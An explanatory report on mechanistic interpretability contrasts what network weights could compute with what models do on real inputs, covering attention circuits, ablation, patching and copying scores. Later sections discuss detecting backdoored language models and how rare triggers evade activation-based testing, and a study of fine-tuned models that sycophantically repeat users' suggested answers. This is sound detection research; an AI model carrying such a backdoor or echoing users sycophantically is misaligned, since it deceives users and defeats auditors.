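# What a Network's Weights Could Compute and What the Network Computes on Real Inputs

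## Weights, activations and the basic tests

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers inside it. These numbers are either weights or activations. Training sets the weights by automatically adjusting them in small steps over a very large number of examples until the network predicts well, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from the weights and each new input.

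A single neuron illustrates the difference. Suppose it has two inputs, with weights 2 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the products, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. On the input (3, 1) its activation is 5. On the input (0, 4) the sum is −4, so its activation is 0. Anyone can work out from the weights alone that a large enough first input would make this neuron active. Whether such inputs ever occur depends on the rest of the network and on what people give it. Whether anything later in the network depends on the neuron's output also can't be determined from its weights. Researchers have found a good deal of structure in weights, but a recurring difficulty is finding out how much of it matters when the network runs on ordinary inputs.

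### From text to prediction

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. Given these tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The token embedding, a table of weights written $W_E$, holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text, so it starts with one vector per position.

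A series of layers then adds to these vectors. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to pass information to one another. Researchers say that a component "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds its result. The vectors may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

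Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by an input matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each number (such as the cut-off at zero in the example above), and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Every MLP neuron therefore has a read direction and a write direction, and its activation determines how much of the write direction the MLP adds to the stream.

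After the last layer the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since every component only ever adds to the stream, the logits split into a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

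$$\text{logits} = W_U\Big(x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} h(x) + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m(x)\Big)$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding of the current token, and $h(x)$ and $m(x)$ are the outputs of each head and each MLP at that position. Multiplying a single component's output by $W_U$ therefore shows which tokens' logits it directly raises or lowers, leaving aside its influence on later components.

A transformer normalises the vector before each read and again before the unembedding. Analysts can fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights, but not the division by a scale factor that depends on the vector itself. A connection strength computed from the weights is therefore correct only up to a multiplier that changes from input to input.

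Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For a language model, the loss at one position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. Researchers usually report the average loss over many positions in many texts.

### Where an attention head looks and what it writes

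At each position an attention head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, using three weight matrices: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. To decide how much position $i$ takes from an earlier position $j$, the head forms the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ (multiply matching entries and add up). Softmax converts the scores for position $i$ into proportions that sum to one, which are the head's attention pattern, $A_{ij}$. The head then averages the values in those proportions, multiplies by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

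$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices enter only as two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The choice of positions to attend to depends on $W_{QK}$. What the head writes, once it attends somewhere, depends on $W_{OV}$. Both products act on residual-stream vectors, which mean little to a human reader, so Elhage and colleagues multiply them out to the vocabulary at both ends:

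$$\text{QK circuit} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad \text{OV circuit} = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

The QK and OV circuits are each a table with a row and a column for every token. An entry of the QK circuit shows how strongly the head attends from one token to another. An entry of the OV circuit shows how much the head raises or lowers the logit of one token when it attends to another. If the OV circuit has large positive entries where the row and column are the same token, the head makes any token it attends to more likely to come next. Copying scores summarize this tendency in one number.

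A single head can help predict both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" if its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes attention to "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". But because the two circuits are separate, the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues call such side effects bugs, and they follow from the form of the equations alone.

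Some care is needed in using the tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each has 2.5 billion entries, so people look at the largest entries or at summary statistics. QK entries are comparable only along a row, that is, for one attending token, because softmax works on the scores of one position at a time. And the tables treat the head as if it read token embeddings and wrote straight to the logits. That is exact for a model with a single attention layer, apart from normalisation and the handling of word order. In a deeper model the stream also contains whatever earlier components have written, and later components may transform what the head adds. (Notation varies too. Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns. Ferrando and colleagues treat them as rows, so the same products appear in reverse as $W_V W_O$ and $W_Q W_K^\top$.)

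### Virtual weights and superposition

Two components in different layers have no weight matrix between them, yet one can affect the other through the residual stream. Because writing is addition and reading is multiplication, the strength of that link is itself a product of weights. If an earlier component writes with matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads with matrix $W_I^2$, the virtual weight between them is

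$$W_I^2\, W_O^1$$

The virtual weight between two MLP neurons is a single number. If the earlier neuron writes the direction (1, 0, 2) and the later neuron reads the direction (3, 5, −1), the virtual weight is their dot product, 3 + 0 − 2 = 1. An activation of 4 in the earlier neuron then adds 4 to the later neuron's input, before normalisation. A later attention head reads through three matrices, so an earlier component can have a virtual weight into its queries, keys or values. The query and key weights affect where the head attends, and the value weights affect what information it moves.

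Virtual weights are hard to interpret because individual dimensions of the stream generally do not each carry one recognisable thing. The architecture does not single out the stream's individual coordinates, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix to match without changing the model's behaviour. Individual MLP neurons are more likely to be meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but researchers have often found neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts.

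The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction in activation space that stands for some concept. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a space with several thousand dimensions can hold a very large number of almost perpendicular ones. If only a few features are present at a time, their small overlaps cause limited interference. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since such neurons can arise in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, it matters a great deal for reading weights, because two unrelated features that overlap slightly will have a nonzero virtual weight between them. Some of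 these accidental connections, known as interference weights, can be large.

To find features directly, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Each direction is called a dictionary feature, and researchers hope it represents one concept. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each of its features has a read direction and a write direction, as a neuron does. Virtual weights between transcoder features can therefore be computed with the same dot product as before. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only approximate the activations they model.

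### Recording, ablation and patching

The simplest test is to run the network on some text and record the activations. A recording shows which inputs make a neuron active, or where a head attends. It cannot show whether an activation affected the output, because later layers may not use it. To test that, a researcher has to change the activation during a run and recompute everything after it.

Ablation is the bluntest such change. The researcher overwrites a component's output, leaves the weights and the rest of the run alone, and measures what happens. Something has to go in the place of the old output, though, and as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value that would mean "this component is absent". Three substitutes are in common use:

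- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component produced on a different input, often one picked at random.

Zero ablation and mean ablation measure different things. A component's output on a given input is its average output plus a deviation particular to that input. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses this distinction to explain why the two methods can rank heads differently. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for the model. If later layers depend on a component's average output, removing that average can hurt the model's performance even though it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation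 avoids this problem, but its results depend on the reference set used to compute the average, and an average over encyclopedia articles may differ a good deal from an average over computer code.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage that replacing a component's output can cause into two kinds. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Resampling risks spoofing because a value taken from another sentence carries information about that sentence. The paper proposes optimal ablation, which replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm on average. No replacement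 that ignores the input can do less harm on average, because a random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants, and the average harm of a mixture is never below that of the best constant in it. Some spoofing may remain if every available value conveys some information.

Activation patching gives finer control by copying activations between runs on two inputs that differ in one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved value. They check whether the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat the test for every component of interest. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location,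 so a component that tracks only those shared properties gives the same output in both runs, and patching it has no effect.

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, whose answer is under study, and a corrupted prompt, and its results can depend on the direction of the patch. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. If a later step needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one does not fix it. If the step needs only one of the two, restoring either one works, but corrupting only one has no visible effect. A null result in one direction is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role. Path patching is a narrower variant that changes only what one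 chosen later component receives, so it tests a single connection of the kind that a virtual weight describes.

### Measuring the change

The size of an effect depends on the yardstick, and three are common. The rise in loss over a body of text shows how much worse the model predicts in general. For a narrow task the usual measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

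$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{right}) - \text{logit}(\text{wrong})$$

In patching experiments, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale it so that 0 means the corrupted run's score and 1 means the clean run's:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

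The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two complete sets of output probabilities, $P$ from the intact model and $Q$ from the altered one:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero only when the output distributions are identical. Unlike the loss, it increases even when a change improves the model's predictions, but it also picks up shifts unrelated to the task. Logit difference ignores any change that moves the logits of the correct and wrong answers equally. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They also warn against relying on raw probability, since adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

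In a made-up example adapted from theirs, the prompt is "Nobel Peace" and the right continuation is "Prize". One attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer, given both words, raises the logit of "Prize". For simplicity, the only alternative is "Treaty". The intact model has logits of 12 for "Prize" and 7 for "Treaty", a difference of 5, which gives "Prize" a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. If the head's output is replaced with zeros, the neuron receives only "Peace", and the logits become 7.5 and 7. The logit difference falls to 0.5, the probability of "Prize" falls to 0.62, and the loss rises to 0.47. The KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.44. "Prize" is still the top answer, so a test that only counted correct answers would show no effect. Under mean ablation the drop might be smaller, if the head's average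 output happens to favour "Prize". These numbers are for one prompt, and on text that never mentions the Nobel prizes the same ablation could leave the output almost unchanged.

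## Capacity, use and causal load

The Nobel example involves three separate facts about an attention head: its capacity (what its weights allow it to do), its use (what it did on that prompt), and its causal load (how much the output depended on it).

A component's capacity is what it would do if it received a given input, whether or not it ever does. Mathematically, capacity is a function from any vector the component could read to the vector it would then write, and the weights and architecture fix that function completely. Use is what the component does on inputs from a stated distribution $D$, such as the model's training text. Causal load is how much the model's output on $D$ changes when somebody removes or alters the component, or some smaller structure $s$ inside it:

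$$\text{load}_D(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,d\big(M(x),\,M_{\setminus s}(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the intact model, $M_{\setminus s}$ is the model without the structure, $d$ measures the difference between two outputs (such as the KL divergence), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs $x$ from $D$. Unlike capacity, use and causal load are defined only for a particular $D$, and causal load also depends on what replaces the structure and on the choice of $d$.

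### Five claims that sound alike

A researcher who finds a copying pattern in a head's weights may write that the model "has a copying head". That phrase can mean any of five things, which require different tests.

- The structure is present. The pattern exists in the weights and is stronger than chance would produce. Every random matrix has a largest entry, so the test is a comparison with an untrained network or with the same weights in shuffled order.
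- The structure is active. Inputs from $D$ bring it into play: the neuron's activation rises above zero, or the head attends to tokens on which its OV circuit does something. Recording activations settles this.
- The structure is effective, meaning that removing or altering it changes the output on $D$. Ablation and patching test this, with a measure such as KL divergence.
- The structure is helpful. The loss on $D$ is lower with it than without it. The ablation can be the same one, but the researcher has to look at the sign of the change in loss.
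- The structure is the mechanism of some behaviour, or a part of it. It carries out the step that a proposed explanation assigns to it. Testing this takes an intervention whose result the explanation predicts and its rivals do not.

An active structure may have no effect on the network's predictions, or it may make them worse. Zeroing a head removes its average output as well as its copying pattern, so a large effect doesn't show that the copying pattern was responsible. To test the pattern, the researcher has to remove only the copying part of the OV circuit.

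Researchers use "mechanism" in different senses. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a narrow definition, favoured in recent work on causal interpretability, which requires an explanation to give a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), however, a great number of studies treat finding the components that affect a behaviour as if that already explained it. In this report's terms, these studies show that a component is effective and then call it the mechanism.

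### What a mechanism claim needs besides the weights

We can derive conditional statements from a network's weights. For example, if a copying head attends to a token, the logit of that token goes up. Establishing that a model uses this head to complete repeated surnames requires four more premises.

For the head to help predict a repeated surname, it must attend to the earlier mention. The vector there must also be close to the plain token embedding assumed in the OV circuit analysis, despite what earlier layers have added. Even then, later components may cancel the boost to the surname's logit, or the surname may already be so probable that the boost hardly matters.

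Finally, the boost has to play the role that the explanation gives it. If the head boosts every recent noun equally and another component picks out the surname, then "this head selects the surname" is false, even though the head is active, affects the output and probably helps.

Recordings can show where the head attends and what vector it reads, and ablation can show whether the boost remains. Testing the head's role requires a more specific experiment, such as replacing its output with its output from a text about a different person and checking whether the model now writes that person's surname. Several routes through a network can raise the same logit, so observing that the weights would produce an effect and that the effect occurs isn't enough to establish the head's role.

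### A copying head in numbers

Take a head whose OV circuit is 5 times the identity matrix. Attending to a token with proportion $a$ adds $5a$ to that token's logit and nothing to any other, so this is a perfect copier. It attends over ten positions holding different tokens. The first is a start token that opens every text. It gets an attention score of 4, but its value vector is zero, so attention to it moves nothing. The other nine positions score 0. Softmax gives each of those nine

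$$\frac{1}{e^{4}+9} = \frac{1}{63.6} \approx 0.016, \qquad 5 \times 0.016 \approx 0.08$$

so the perfect copier adds about 0.08 to the logit of each token it copies. Now suppose that a rare trigger in the text gives one matching position a score of 8. That position gets

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{4}+8} = \frac{2981}{3044} \approx 0.98, \qquad 5 \times 0.98 \approx 4.9$$

The copier raises the matching token's logit by 4.9. If this token is the right continuation and the rest of the model gives it a probability of 0.05, the loss without the copier is 3.00. With the copier, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

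If a second head, the canceller, lowers the same logit by 4.9 whenever the trigger appears, the copier has no net influence on the intact model's output. The effect of ablating the copier then depends on how the canceller works. If the canceller reads what the copier wrote and writes the opposite, ablating the copier also removes the canceller's effect, and the output doesn't change. If the canceller attends to the matching token directly, it still lowers the logit without the copier, and the right token's probability falls to 0.0004.

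| Situation | OV circuit of the copier | Recorded attention to the match | Direct effect on its logit | Loss before and after ablating the copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 5 × identity | 0.016 | +0.08 | changes by 0.08 at most |
| Trigger, copier alone | 5 × identity | 0.98 | +4.9 | 0.13 → 3.00 |
| Trigger, canceller reads the copier's output | 5 × identity | 0.98 | +4.9 | 3.00 → 3.00 |
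| Trigger, canceller reads the token itself | 5 × identity | 0.98 | +4.9 | 3.00 → 7.84 |

The OV circuit is the same in every row. Recording separates the triggered rows from the untriggered one but cannot tell whether the 4.9 reaches the output. Ablation is the only test here that separates the triggered rows from one another, and the last of them is awkward. Judged by ablation alone, the copier looks more important there than when it worked unopposed, yet removing both heads would leave the output exactly as it was. Someone who ablated only the copier would conclude that it strongly promotes the right answer. In the intact model the two heads together do nothing. (Networks can also compensate for a missing component in subtler ways, which is one of the known limits of ablation.)

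The averages so far cover only triggered text. Let $f$ be the share of positions where the trigger occurs, and assume that the small boosts elsewhere help and harm about equally. With no canceller, removing the copier raises the average loss over all positions by $2.87f$. This increase is 0.029 if the trigger occurs at one position in 100, and 0.0003 if it occurs at one in 10,000, which would round to zero in most reports of average loss.

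A small test may not contain the trigger at all. If the trigger occurs at a fraction $f$ of positions, the chance that $n$ independent positions include at least one is $1-(1-f)^n$. For $f$ = 1/10,000, that chance is about 10% with 1,000 positions, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000. Even a large clean test supports only a statement like "rarer than one in 10,000 on text of this kind". That frequency doesn't matter if an attacker knows the trigger, because the attacker can put it in every prompt.

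### The case for reading weights first

The QK circuit in this example contains the entry that gives the match its score of 8, whether or not any test text includes the trigger. This is the main argument for starting with the weights. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) applies it to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Activation-based methods analyse what a model does on the inputs supplied, so they can miss a backdoor unless somebody already knows its trigger. Searching for the trigger may also fail, because cryptographers know how to build backdoors that no efficient search can set off.

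Kabra and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about the weights of tiny transformers, such as whether a matrix has unusually concentrated values. The training set contained only harmless abnormalities and no backdoors. On one standard type of backdoor, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.93, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Over a mix of four attack types, some of them designed to evade detection, it reached 0.81. It did worst, at 0.74, on triggers in the last position, which largely bypass the attention weights that carry the usual signature of a backdoor.

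That looks promising, but the transformers had about 2,000 parameters. At the setting that caught 94% of the backdoored models, the detector also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one flagged model in 22 would be backdoored. Kabra and colleagues also acknowledge that their detector picks up statistical correlates of backdoors, so in the terms above it shows that something suspicious is present, but not what it does.

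Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a different reason for going to the weights. Dictionary features show which concepts are present in an activation, but not how the MLP's weights build them out of earlier ones. In an ordinary MLP that is hard to work out, because the nonlinear function mixes the inputs in complicated ways. Pearce and colleagues therefore study a variant that drops this function and multiplies two linear projections together entry by entry, $g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$. The layer's effect on any chosen output direction is then an exact sum of squares:

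$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the weights alone. Each of its eigenvectors $v_i$ is an input pattern, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ gives how strongly that pattern raises or lowers the output. In image classifiers only a few eigenvalues were large, and their patterns looked like strokes of the corresponding digit.

The equation describes what the network would compute for any given input, and Pearce and colleagues tested it by running the networks. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, so the discarded ones had almost no effect on how well the networks classified real digits. They also used the eigenvectors to construct images that fool the classifier, which shows that these patterns can drive the output. In classifiers trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors put weight on stray pixels in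 unusual places, a sign of overfitting that is visible even without an image that exposes it.

The same decomposition recovered a puzzle classifier's rule, which was to compare each image with one secret picture of a "1" and with that picture's negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. The method's main limitation is that it needs a network built to suit it. It does not apply to the puzzle's original network, so Pearce and colleagues used a bilinear one instead.

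### Language models that read weights

Reading weights by hand is slow, and in November 2026 several groups tried using general-purpose language models instead. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) printed the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as text and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without tools, which game the network played. With 99% confidence, it correctly answered Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

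Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the test with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models correctly named the game for all four of the researchers' networks in each of three runs. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights.

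But the networks made it easy. Each one reads a 10 × 10 board with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. During training, the weights for a cell where nothing ever appears get no updates and keep their small starting values. The first layer therefore ends up close to a map of where things were, and a person can see the same map in a simple heatmap. This qualifies the conditional argument a little, because training can leave traces in the weights about which inputs occurred.

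Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra recovered the layouts, including the nine holes of a Whac-A-Mole board. In a less-trained network that used only six of the holes, it found exactly those six. Astra mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally means "do nothing", but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

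The most demanding check used a Breakout network that Astra had written weight by weight, without training. Two models each translated the weights into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 board positions tested. Few explanations of a network have passed such a complete test. But this network was easy to translate because only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero and its units acted as on/off switches, so the models were recovering a program that another model had compiled. Opus 5.5 had also written a Breakout network, with units that switched more gradually. The translation of that network into rules was exact only for the input distribution of boards that can occur in a real game, and the rules and the network could give different results on impossible boards.

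Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a sharper split between tracing a network's arithmetic and identifying what its features and outputs represent. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers and checked its answers against the real parameters and data. On a network trained on a standard dataset of ten kinds of object, Claude correctly found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. After Ahmed renumbered the outputs, Claude found the two groups at their new positions but named their members by the standard numbering, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. On a network that sorts satellite photographs, it correctly linked a "dark green" feature to output 4 but called that output "frog". The feature responds most to trees. Claude could trace the link from feature to output in the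 weights, but identifying the trees required the data, which it did not have.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) comes closest to testing capacity against use in attention heads. Kundu trained three small character-level language models, removed the embedding and unembedding, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying. Claude could do arithmetic on the weights but not run the network. To check its answers, Kundu ran the full models on random characters repeated twice and measured where each head attended. Claude's list included the strongest copying head in all 15 runs, but often also included heads that barely copied. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra the same question about their own models. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, rates the result among the better-checked parts of Takehi and colleagues' work because Astra's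 list matched the measured heads exactly in all three models.

Kundu's other test on heads used three pairs of fine-tuned models. In each pair, one model answers questions honestly and the other repeats whatever answer the user suggests. Claude, given only the weights, picked the sycophantic model in all six runs (two per pair) by looking for heads whose OV circuits strongly copy answer labels such as "A" or "3". The heads it named were in the last layers. Kundu then recorded attention on 200 new prompts. To pass, a named head had to attend to the user's suggestion at least twice as much in the sycophantic model as in the honest one, and by a margin of at least 0.10. The heads chosen from the weights failed every time, while the heads in layers 11 and 12 that Claude named when it could also view attention patterns passed every time.

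Here the weights pointed to the right model but apparently the wrong heads. The late heads may still have mattered, since they gave the suggestion about 0.08 of their attention in the sycophantic models, against 0.01 to 0.03 in the honest ones. A head's direct effect is its attention multiplied by its OV entry, so a very strong copier can matter even with a small share of attention. Kundu did not ablate either group of heads, so the causal load of both is unknown.

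For auditing, the results so far resemble those of the trained detector. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two 190-million-parameter language models, one of which had learned to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra picked the poisoned model in all ten runs but never found the trigger. It pointed to some rare tokens whose embeddings had changed during training, probably because they appeared in the gibberish.

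Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair a model, an intervention that gives evidence about whether a structure in the network affects its behavior, as well as whether it is present. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, often gets stuck in loops while reasoning. With a budget of 50 practice runs, Astra traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs of two layers write, and removed it by editing 0.016% of the weights. The score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Kundu gave Claude the same task, and the score rose from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% with quite different edits, all at the output. These edits made the model's choice of words more random and changed the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends its reasoning. Since both repairs helped a great deal, the improvement alone can't show that Astra's direction caused the looping.

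### How-possibly and how-actually

Philosophers of science had a name for this problem long before transformers. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes a how-possibly explanation, which describes parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from a how-actually explanation, which describes the ones that do. Craver's example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse, whose equations described the impulse very well before anyone knew how ions cross the cell membrane. The model became an explanation only after later work on that mechanism.

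A structure read from weights has more support than most how-possibly explanations, because its parts certainly exist and the arithmetic linking them is known. It is still conjecture that those parts produce the network's behavior on the inputs in question. Even after a successful intervention, more than one explanation may fit the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether mechanistic explanations of a network are unique and suggests stricter criteria based on causal abstraction, which requires that intervening on a step in a simplified causal model have the same result as intervening on the corresponding part of the network.

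In living neural networks, one wiring diagram can support several active circuits. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its complete wiring diagram, or connectome, for decades. But *Light, heat, action*, a review of fruit fly behaviour, judges that diagram insufficient to explain what the worm does, because internal states and experience change how well the connections work. According to *Women in Neuroscience*, Eve Marder found that a single small circuit controlling the stomach in crabs and their relatives changes its activity when different signalling chemicals reach it. Diao, Elliott and colleagues (2017) write in *Neuromodulatory connectivity defines the structure of a behavioral neural network* that in flies, too, these chemicals can reconfigure a circuit and change its output.

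The parallel between connectomes and transformers holds only in part. A connectome leaves out physical causes of behaviour. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps chemical signalling in the worm, much of which runs outside the synaptic wiring. A transformer's weights leave out only the input, and everything else can be calculated once the input is given. But the input determines each head's attention pattern and which neurons rise above zero, so the network uses different parts of the same fixed weights on different texts.

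Wiring diagrams also show why it can help to read the structure first. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes how researchers mapping the fruit fly's nerve cord noticed eight neurons connected to the giant fibre neurons, which trigger the fly's escape. No functional study had suggested a role for these eight neurons. The researchers predicted from the wiring that the neurons would modulate the escape circuit. When they switched the eight neurons on with light, the giant fibres became more excitable.

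## How well copying and composition scores predict what attention heads do

Researchers use two scores to choose which attention heads to examine. A copying score estimates from a head's weights whether the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. A composition score estimates how strongly one head's output feeds into a later head. Researchers can compute both without running the model on text, and each score reduces a very large matrix to one number. Both worked fairly well in transformers with one or two layers. In larger models, estimates of what a head writes have mostly remained reliable, but raw composition scores have not, and researchers have had to split the matrices into parts to get a usable signal.

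### Eigenvalues as a sign of copying

The OV circuit $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has one column for each token the head could attend to, and a copying head has large positive numbers on its diagonal. To summarise the billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues look at the eigenvalues of $M$. An eigenvector $v$ is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scale:

$$Mv = \lambda v$$

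Here $v$ gives a weight to every token in the vocabulary. It might be positive for plural nouns and negative for singular ones. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to plural nouns (very roughly) raises the logits of plural nouns and lowers those of singular ones, which is a loose kind of copying. If $\lambda$ is negative, the head tends to lower the logits of whichever group it attends to. Some eigenvalues are complex. These come in pairs and mean that the matrix partly turns one mixture of tokens into another.

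A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. Copying needs positive ones, so a head whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to have got that way by accident. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes out the usual summary:

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

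The score is 1 if every eigenvalue is positive, −1 if every one is negative, and near 0 for a random matrix. Its numerator equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $M$, which is the total effect that tokens have on their own logits. The score takes little compute because moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged. They can therefore be computed from a matrix as wide as the head, often 64 by 64, instead of the huge token-by-token table.

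In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads scored as copying heads, and reading through the largest entries of the tables gave the same impression. They warn, however, that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying "on average" and not proof. A vocabulary of two tokens is enough to show why:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

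The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 3/3 = 1, the maximum. But the second column shows that attending to the second token adds 3 to the first token's logit and subtracts 1 from the second token's. The head promotes the first token whatever it attends to, so it isn't copying in any useful sense.

The problem arises because the eigenvectors, (3, −2) and (1, −1), are only about 11 degrees apart. The second token's vector, (0, 1), equals (3, −2) − 3 × (1, −1), a small difference between two larger vectors. The matrix doubles (3, −2) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so it maps (0, 1) to (6, −4) − (3, −3) = (3, −1). The second entry is the token's effect on itself, and it is negative even though both eigenvalues are positive. This can't happen when the eigenvalues are positive and the eigenvectors are perpendicular.

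Copying could also be measured, for example, as the share of tokens that raise their own logit more than any other token's. The matrix above scores one half on that measure. Elhage and colleagues tried several such definitions on their models, and all of them indicated copying, but they considered none fully robust. It is also unclear whether copying should include information other than tokens. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy the gender, plurality and tense of nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

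A copying score, even a correct one, doesn't measure where the head attends. Adhikari trained tiny attention-only transformers on a simplified version of a standard test, indirect object identification. In the full version, the prompt is a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In a model with one head, every name strongly raised its own logit in the OV circuit, so the head clearly copied names. The model still failed the task because its last position attended about equally to both names, giving each a probability of about one half.

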